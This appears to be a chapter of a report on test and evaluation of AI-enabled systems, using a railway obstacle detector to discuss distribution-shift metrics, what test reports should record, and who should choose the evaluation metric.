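A monitor based on distance detects unfamiliar inputs, which are not always dangerous. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed such methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and found that some researchers treat "out-of-distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". They describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, though networks often become very uncertain there. But the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) does not cover such conditions, so nobody can promise that the robot will be safe in them.

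A model can also fail on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a traffic-sign detector for European cars can fail. The sign may be Chinese, which puts it outside the detector's operational design domain. It may be European but appear in very few training images. Or the training data may cover the sign well, but the detector may have failed to learn it. A distance from the training data can reveal the first two problems, but it will be small in the third case, so only a test with labelled images will find the failure.

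*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when new conditions make the current decision inadequate by more than a set tolerance. To use such a monitor, the railway would need to know how much worse its decisions had become, which is hard to measure while the train is running because nobody labels the obstacles.

Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers for judging a monitor by its accuracy instead of its effect on the whole system. The earlier sum can include the monitor. In the second estimate, the farthest grade makes up 2% of cases. If the monitor recognises 95% of those cases and the fallback always works, the overall failure rate drops from 2.31% to 1.36%. If the detector misses every obstacle in the 5% that the monitor doesn't recognise, the rate is 1.41%. If the monitor also raises an alarm in 5% of cases outside that grade, 72% of its alarms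 are unnecessary. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it.

The fallback is often the weakest part of this calculation. Lohn points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. A train can brake, but it may need several hundred metres to stop. If a monitor detects fog only once the train is in it, the train may not stop in time to avoid hitting a person just ahead. The operator could instead use weather reports to restrict the system before the journey starts.

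### What the test report must record

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why the results of particular AI tests are hard to generalise. Small changes in the input can alter the output, the output depends on the training data in complex ways, and developers change their systems quickly. Another tester can therefore judge a result only if the report identifies the exact version of the detector and explains how the first tester reached the verdict. For a verdict based on distances, the report needs at least the following.

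| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Source, dates, places and journeys for the training, test and operational data; who labelled them; any overlap between them |
| Factors | The list of conditions, the boundaries between their values, and the source of the estimated frequencies |
| Representation | Condition labels, simple properties or embeddings; for embeddings, the network, its version and the layer |
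| Metric and direction | The formula, settings such as kernel width or smoothing, and which dataset is the reference |
| Sample sizes | Images, obstacles and independent journeys in each set, with the distance that arises by chance at those sizes |
| Validation | The kinds of shift used to check the metric, the kind left out of the fit, and the prediction errors beside those of simple baselines |
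| Thresholds | Every limit, the reason for it, and whether the tester set it before or after seeing the results |
| Conditions not tested | Every intended condition or combination with too few test images, and what the tester assumed about it |

The report should also give the number of obstacles and misses in each grade, so that the operator of a foggier line can re-weight the results.

If some conditions have no test images, the tester can report a range for the overall failure rate. Suppose the test included no images from the farthest grade. If that grade makes up 0.1% of cases, the overall failure rate is between 1.33% and 1.43%, depending on whether the detector finds all or none of the obstacles in it. If the grade makes up 2% of cases, the range is 1.31% to 3.31%, so the tester cannot say whether the system meets a limit of 2%.

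## Who should choose the metric

So far the tester has chosen the metric, but a developer, a train driver or a standards body could do it instead. The argument for leaving the choice to trained testers runs as follows:

1. No metric suits every system and every purpose.
2. A sound choice takes knowledge of the model, the environment and statistics.
3. The choice can decide whether a system passes.
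4. Nobody should make a choice that can decide a verdict if they gain from the result.
5. The choice should therefore rest with someone who has training in all three fields and is independent of the developer.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory wants a "knowledgeable and independent" evaluator and advises evaluators to define a distance, but it stops short of arguing that they should have the final say over which distance to use.

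Experiments support the claim that no metric suits everything. In the wireless simulations, the same distance predicted losses well for compression but poorly for line of sight. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* makes a similar point about measures of reliability. A model that looks for tumours should flag unfamiliar types of tumour, but resistance to tampering usually matters less in medical imaging than in content moderation. The fog-and-night example showed that the choice of metric can reverse a recommendation.

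A mistake about the statistics, the network or the railway can lead to a poor choice of metric. Someone who knows only statistics may pick an embedding that doesn't capture a person far from the camera. Someone who knows only the network may count 1,000 frames from 20 journeys as 1,000 independent images, and someone who knows only the railway may not realise that the detector is sensitive to image compression.

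But this only shows that the decision requires all three kinds of knowledge, which could come from three different people. Expertise also matters less if the tester can check the metric by experiment, because a distance that predicts losses on a held-out kind of shift is useful whoever proposed it. Somebody still has to decide which kinds of shift to include in the experiment, and that takes much the same knowledge.

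### Developers and evaluators

MIT Lincoln Laboratory divides a model's life into three phases. In the design phase, the developer trains the model and compares versions on validation data, a part of the training data held back for this purpose. In the evaluation phase, a separate evaluator tests the model on data the developer has not seen. If the evaluator is not satisfied, the developer revises the model and the evaluator tests it again. In the deployment phase, users monitor its performance. In US defence projects, the developer is often a contractor, and the evaluator is often a government team or an outside body.

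Developers want a model that works in the field, but according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory they are also "very strongly motivated" to meet the evaluator's criteria. Evaluators can use this motivation to encourage good design, but it becomes a problem if a developer can improve the measured result more easily than the model.

The set difference between operating and training data, for example, counts a combination as present even if it occurs only once. In the earlier example, the training data lacked foggy days and rainy nights. A developer who knew the metric could add one image of each and reduce the set difference from 2/5 to 0 while barely changing the detector. Requiring several hundred images from separate journeys for each combination would make this much harder.

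Developers can also change distances from the training data by adding images to it. Suppose it contains 1,000 daylight images with a mean brightness of 140 and 1,000 twilight images with a mean of 60, so the overall mean is 100. The distance to a night test set with a mean of 40 is then 60. If the developer adds 2,000 more daylight images, the overall mean rises to 120 and the distance to 80. A detector that just meets the requirement at night would seem to tolerate a third more change, although it is no better at night than before. The tester can prevent this by measuring all distances from a fixed reference dataset.

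Keeping the metric secret would also prevent such tricks, but then an honest developer would not know which conditions to prepare for. It is usually better to publish the conditions and the metric and keep the test images secret. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes several ways to protect the images. The evaluator can use a new test set each time, or require the developer to hand over the model so that the images never leave the evaluator. The evaluator can also send the images without labels and score the answers, although the developer could then label the images and train on them.

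Repeated tests on the same images reveal information about them, even if the developer never sees them. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true detection rate of 90%, and the evaluator tests them all on the same 500 obstacles. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 92.5% by luck alone. Versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but it grows with the number of attempts.

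### Whether enough trained testers exist

The argument is of little practical use without trained testers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found a serious shortage of them in the US Air Force. One speaker told the committee that the Air Force's testers were "not classically trained" for this kind of work. Several speakers said that nobody had established how many people in the Air Force had AI skills or experience of testing AI. The committee suggested finding out with a survey, modelled on an existing online test of programming skills.

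A National Academies committee expected that the Air Force could not build up its AI testing workforce fast enough to meet demand over the next five years. In the meantime, it wanted the Air Force to move people with the right skills into testing and train volunteers from the existing test force. It compared the training to law school, where all students learn the same basics before they specialise. Few Air Force organisations had the necessary expertise, so the committee recommended that outside research centres run the courses. It also wanted people with substantial experience of AI testing to write the curriculum, and expected better results from this than from relying mainly on retraining existing test staff.

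The committee's findings are about AI testing in general, and it did not examine whether testers could choose a distance between datasets. It also considered the Air Force no further behind than most other government organisations. Still, testers who lack basic training in AI are unlikely to know how to set a kernel width.

Experience with conventional software helps only in part. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (2021) compares conventional software testing with AI testing. A software tester writes scripts for individual test cases, while an AI tester usually reports a single overall result, such as accuracy, without listing the cases that failed. If the model falls short, the developer must build a new one, and the tester must obtain new test data so that knowledge of the old data cannot influence the new model.

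The same paper allows the tester to add test cases if the result is too uncertain to show that the model meets the requirement. This is sensible, but a tester without statistical training may not realize that it can make a mistaken pass more likely. Suppose a model is just below the required performance, and the test has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. If the tester responds to a failure by doubling the test set and applying the same rule again, the chance of a mistaken pass rises to about 8%. To avoid this, the tester has to plan the extension in advance and use a stricter rule.

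Some training exists. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers, published a syllabus for AI testing in 2021 that includes pairwise testing and performance measures such as precision and recall. Learning pairwise testing prepares testers well for counting combinations of conditions, but it does not help them choose between FID and the Wasserstein distance. The National Academies mention new credentials in AI testing and data evaluation for US defence testers. To prepare testers for the whole task, a course would also have to cover embeddings, sampling error and the validation of a metric, preferably with exercises in which two reasonable metrics lead to different verdicts.

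### What the Pentagon expects of testers

In 2023 the National Academies also found that the Pentagon's operational testing office, which tests finished systems under realistic conditions, had not yet published formal guidance on AI. The Department of Defense filled part of this gap in February 2025 with a guidebook from a different office, which is responsible for testing during development. The department expects to update the guidebook as the technology and testing methods advance.

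The guidebook divides responsibility for performance measures among several groups. Developers choose the objective function, the quantity that training optimises. Testers make sure developers state which metrics they used for training and evaluation, how they divided the data, and which other measures matter in operation. Programme officials and subject experts then check that the metrics fit the mission. The department warns that using the wrong metric can do more harm than using none.

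It illustrates this with a hypothetical device that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalize missed attacks heavily, and the device will raise more false alarms. Suppose it takes a sample every ten minutes and raises a false alarm on 5% of them. Soldiers would have to put on protective suits about seven times a day, and might soon ignore the alarm. The developer would have met the contract with a device that nobody could use. A statistician could calculate the number of false alarms, but only the soldiers and their commanders can judge how many are tolerable.

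The guidebook is less specific about distances between datasets. It describes detecting changes after deployment by comparing the distribution of recent inputs with that of the data used in development, but it names no measure for the comparison. It does give testers considerable influence over the data. It recommends that they help divide the data into training and test sets, and it says they should insist on approving any data reserved for independent tests.

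For performance metrics, then, the tester acts more like an auditor than the argument for trained testers suggests. An auditor starts from the developer's choice but can object to it. This works reasonably well for measures such as precision and recall, because the tester can calculate all of them from the same results. It works less well for distances, because a developer who shows the tester one distance has already chosen an encoder, a reference dataset and perhaps a direction.

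The department also wants testers involved from the start of development. The National Academies call for much closer technical integration of designers, testers and users than in traditional testing, and CNAS (2024), a think tank on US security, also wants these groups to work together more closely. All three have good reasons, because AI systems change often and a test at the end comes too late to influence the design. But a tester who has worked with the developers for a year has seen many intermediate results and may know which metric would favour the model. The tester may also be reluctant to fail a system they helped design. One solution is for one tester to work with the developers and another, who has seen none of the results, to carry out the final test.

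### The case for developers

Developers know which images they collected, how they altered them and where earlier versions failed. Testers often don't have this information. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (2021) presents AITEST, a testing tool that needs the developer to provide the model's training data and a connection for sending inputs to the model and receiving predictions. Some testers get neither. The Department of Defense notes that in some systems the government cannot query the model separately from the rest of the system.

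Developers can pass on much of what they know without choosing the metric. The department recommends that they write data cards and model cards. A data card records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, how the developer processed them, and their known limitations. A model card describes the model's type, intended uses, and known weaknesses. For the railway, a data card could show that all the night images come from lit stations.

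Some of what developers know is never written in such documents. A developer may remember that an early version mistook puddles for obstacles and suspect that the current one still does. MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests asking developers to predict their model's performance on the unseen test data, and treats a large gap between prediction and result as a sign of overfitting. A tester could ask for separate predictions for fog, darkness and a dirty lens before running the tests. The conditions where the predictions were furthest off would then deserve more tests.

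Letting the developer choose the metric can also hide errors, even if the developer is honest. Suppose the developer used distances between embeddings to decide which images to collect, and the encoder barely distinguishes fog from clear air. The developer would collect too few images of fog, and the same distance would then show no gap in the training data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory treats any test data used to adjust a model as training data from then on. Similar reasoning supports judging the training data with a metric that was not used to collect them.

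### The case for domain experts and operators

Wiesbrock regards a thorough understanding of the environment as the basis of good testing. Train drivers, for example, know where fog gathers and which curves hide the track ahead. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends consulting experts on how likely different inputs are. It also relies on domain expertise to find realistic data outside the training distribution, such as images from a new sensor. Experts can also design a distance themselves. If they choose one such as metres of visibility, the operator can act on the result directly.

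Experts are less reliable at judging which changes matter to a neural network. The National Academies describe the failures of many AI models as non-intuitive and poorly understood even in theory, and the Department of Defense warns that models can be sensitive to features of the data that mean nothing to people. Suppose a software update makes the railway camera compress its images more. A driver might see no difference, and a distance based on weather and light would be zero, but the detector could start missing people who are far away. Drivers might also want extra tests for low sun because it dazzles them, even if the camera works well in it.

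The tester can therefore treat an expert's distance as a first proposal and check it on labelled images. If the detector performs worse on one of two datasets that the experts consider the same, the list of factors is probably incomplete. The experts should still be able to overrule the tester on how serious an error is, because a metric may predict the total number of missed obstacles very well while giving a missed person the same weight as a missed branch.

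### The case for standards bodies

If every tester chooses a different metric, a railway that receives bids from three manufacturers cannot compare their test reports. A standard would solve this problem and prevent anyone from picking a metric after seeing the results. It could also spare small companies the cost of an expert. Standards bodies have begun to deal with AI. According to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, emerging standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 introduce safety life cycles and properties specific to AI. The National Academies advised the Air Force to use a draft technical report on AI and functional safety as a starting point for its own test procedures. The report's working group included people from aviation, robotics, healthcare and the car industry.

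Both documents are about safety in general, but a standard for distances would have to be more specific. A simple default is possible for some purposes. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024) recommends well-known statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to detect or confirm a shift in cybersecurity data. The test is quick, and anyone can repeat it.

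However, a fixed test for a shift is not enough for a verdict. With 100 images in each dataset, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for a property such as brightness has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 100,000 images in each, 0.006 is enough. A standard that required "no significant shift" would therefore be easier to meet with less data. It would penalise a developer for collecting 100,000 images, even if the shift found had no effect on the detector.

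Fixing the test data as well would make results even easier to compare, but *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) calls it a popular fallacy that fixed test sets could serve for certification. It traces the idea to public benchmarks, which researchers use to compare network designs and training methods under identical conditions. Certification instead has to show how one finished model will perform in its own application. Developers can also train for a public test set. Testers could still use a standard metric by applying the same formula to new images each time.

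More seriously, one formula will not suit a weld camera, a train and a medical scanner. A standard could instead prescribe how testers choose and report a metric. It could require them to state the encoder and the direction, measure the distance that arises by chance, check the metric on a held-out kind of shift, and settle on the metric before the final test. For a single application, such as obstacle detection on regional trains, a standards body could also prescribe the metric once several testers had shown that it predicts losses for different detectors.

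### The case for automated selection

A program could calculate many distances and select the one that best predicts the measured losses. It would have no financial interest in the result and would apply the same rule to every manufacturer. Tools already automate parts of this work. AITEST, for example, generates test cases, collects the model's predictions and calculates the metrics, and it can rerun old test cases when the developer changes the model.

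But the people who set up such a program still make the important decisions, because they choose the candidate metrics, the test sets and the purpose. Zhang and colleagues judged their selection methods by separate criteria for three testing purposes, and a program that optimised the criterion for one purpose could select a metric that works poorly for another.

Automatic selection can also pick a metric that did well only by chance. Suppose a program compares 84 distances, as many as Morais and colleagues tried for compression, on ten test sets. If the distances were all unrelated to the losses and independent of one another, the best would still typically have a correlation of about 0.73 with the losses. A tester who saw only that result might find it convincing. The effect is weaker with real metrics because many of them are related to one another, but the program should always test its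 choice on shifts it did not use for the selection.

Automation makes it easier to change the metric after the tests have run. AITEST can apply a newly added metric to existing test cases and results. Testers can use this to find out how much a verdict depends on the metric, but someone could also try one metric after another until the model passes. A record of every metric tried, with the time of each calculation, would reveal this.

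### Dividing the decision

The choice of metric consists of several smaller decisions, which different people can make. The table compares four ways of dividing them.

| Arrangement | Who makes the final choice | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer proposes a metric and the tester checks it | Developer, unless the tester objects | Draws on detailed knowledge of the model | The tester may never see the alternatives |
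| A standard prescribes the metric | Standards body | Results are comparable | The metric may not suit the system |
| A standard sets a default and the tester may depart from it with reasons | Tester, within limits | Keeps some comparability | Needs a trained tester and a second calculation |
| Experts name the factors, the developer gives access, and the tester chooses the metric | Tester | Brings the three kinds of knowledge together | Needs a trained tester and a cooperative developer |

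The argument for trained testers fits best with an arrangement in which experts name the factors, the developer gives access and the tester chooses the metric. No one person has to know everything, but the tester has to understand the others well enough to notice when their information conflicts, for example if the drivers report frequent fog and the data card lists hardly any. This arrangement also works well with a standard default, because the tester can report the standard metric next to the chosen one.

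In the railway case, drivers and weather specialists would first list the conditions on the line and estimate how often each occurs. The developer would provide a data card, a model card and a way to run the detector on any image. The tester would then propose two or three metrics and check whether they predict losses. That check requires seeing some results, so the tester should use an earlier version of the detector or test sets that won't count toward the verdict.

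The tester would then write down the metric, its settings, the reference dataset and the rule for passing, and give the operator a dated copy before the final test began. If the test revealed a flaw in the metric, such as a robustness curve that falls in fog and rises again at night, the tester could add a better metric but would have to report both results.

The required detection rate is a separate decision. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lets evaluators decide what performance to require on data far from the training data. The Department of Defense points out that developers generally cannot decide alone which errors are acceptable. The operator and the safety regulator have a better claim to set the rate than evaluators or developers, because they answer for the risk to passengers and people on the track. The tester can tell them how many more obstacles the system would miss in fog if they lowered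 the requirement from 90% to 80%.

The tester and the developer may still disagree. Wiesbrock warns that without representative tests, this can happen even when both have done good work. They don't need to resolve the disagreement if both metrics lead to the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, the operator should see the detection rate for each condition and an estimate of how often that condition occurs, which usually show where the disagreement comes from.

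A tester separate from the developer still may not be independent. A testing company that gets most of its income from one manufacturer has a reason to choose a lenient metric, and a government team under pressure to meet a deadline may choose one that needs little data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory warns that worries about cost and schedule tempt people to take shortcuts with test sets and requirements. It helps if the operator pays for the test and receives the report at the same time as the developer.

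A small railway may not find a trained tester. It could share one with other railways that use the same detector, since much of the validation would be the same for all of them. Until then, avoiding embeddings would be safer, and the railway could use simple physical quantities such as visibility and light level, with a separate limit for each. Drivers can check these, and a mistake in choosing them is easier to spot than a mistake in choosing an encoder. The railway would still need some statistical advice on how many images to collect, and with only these quantities it would miss problems such as the change in image compression.
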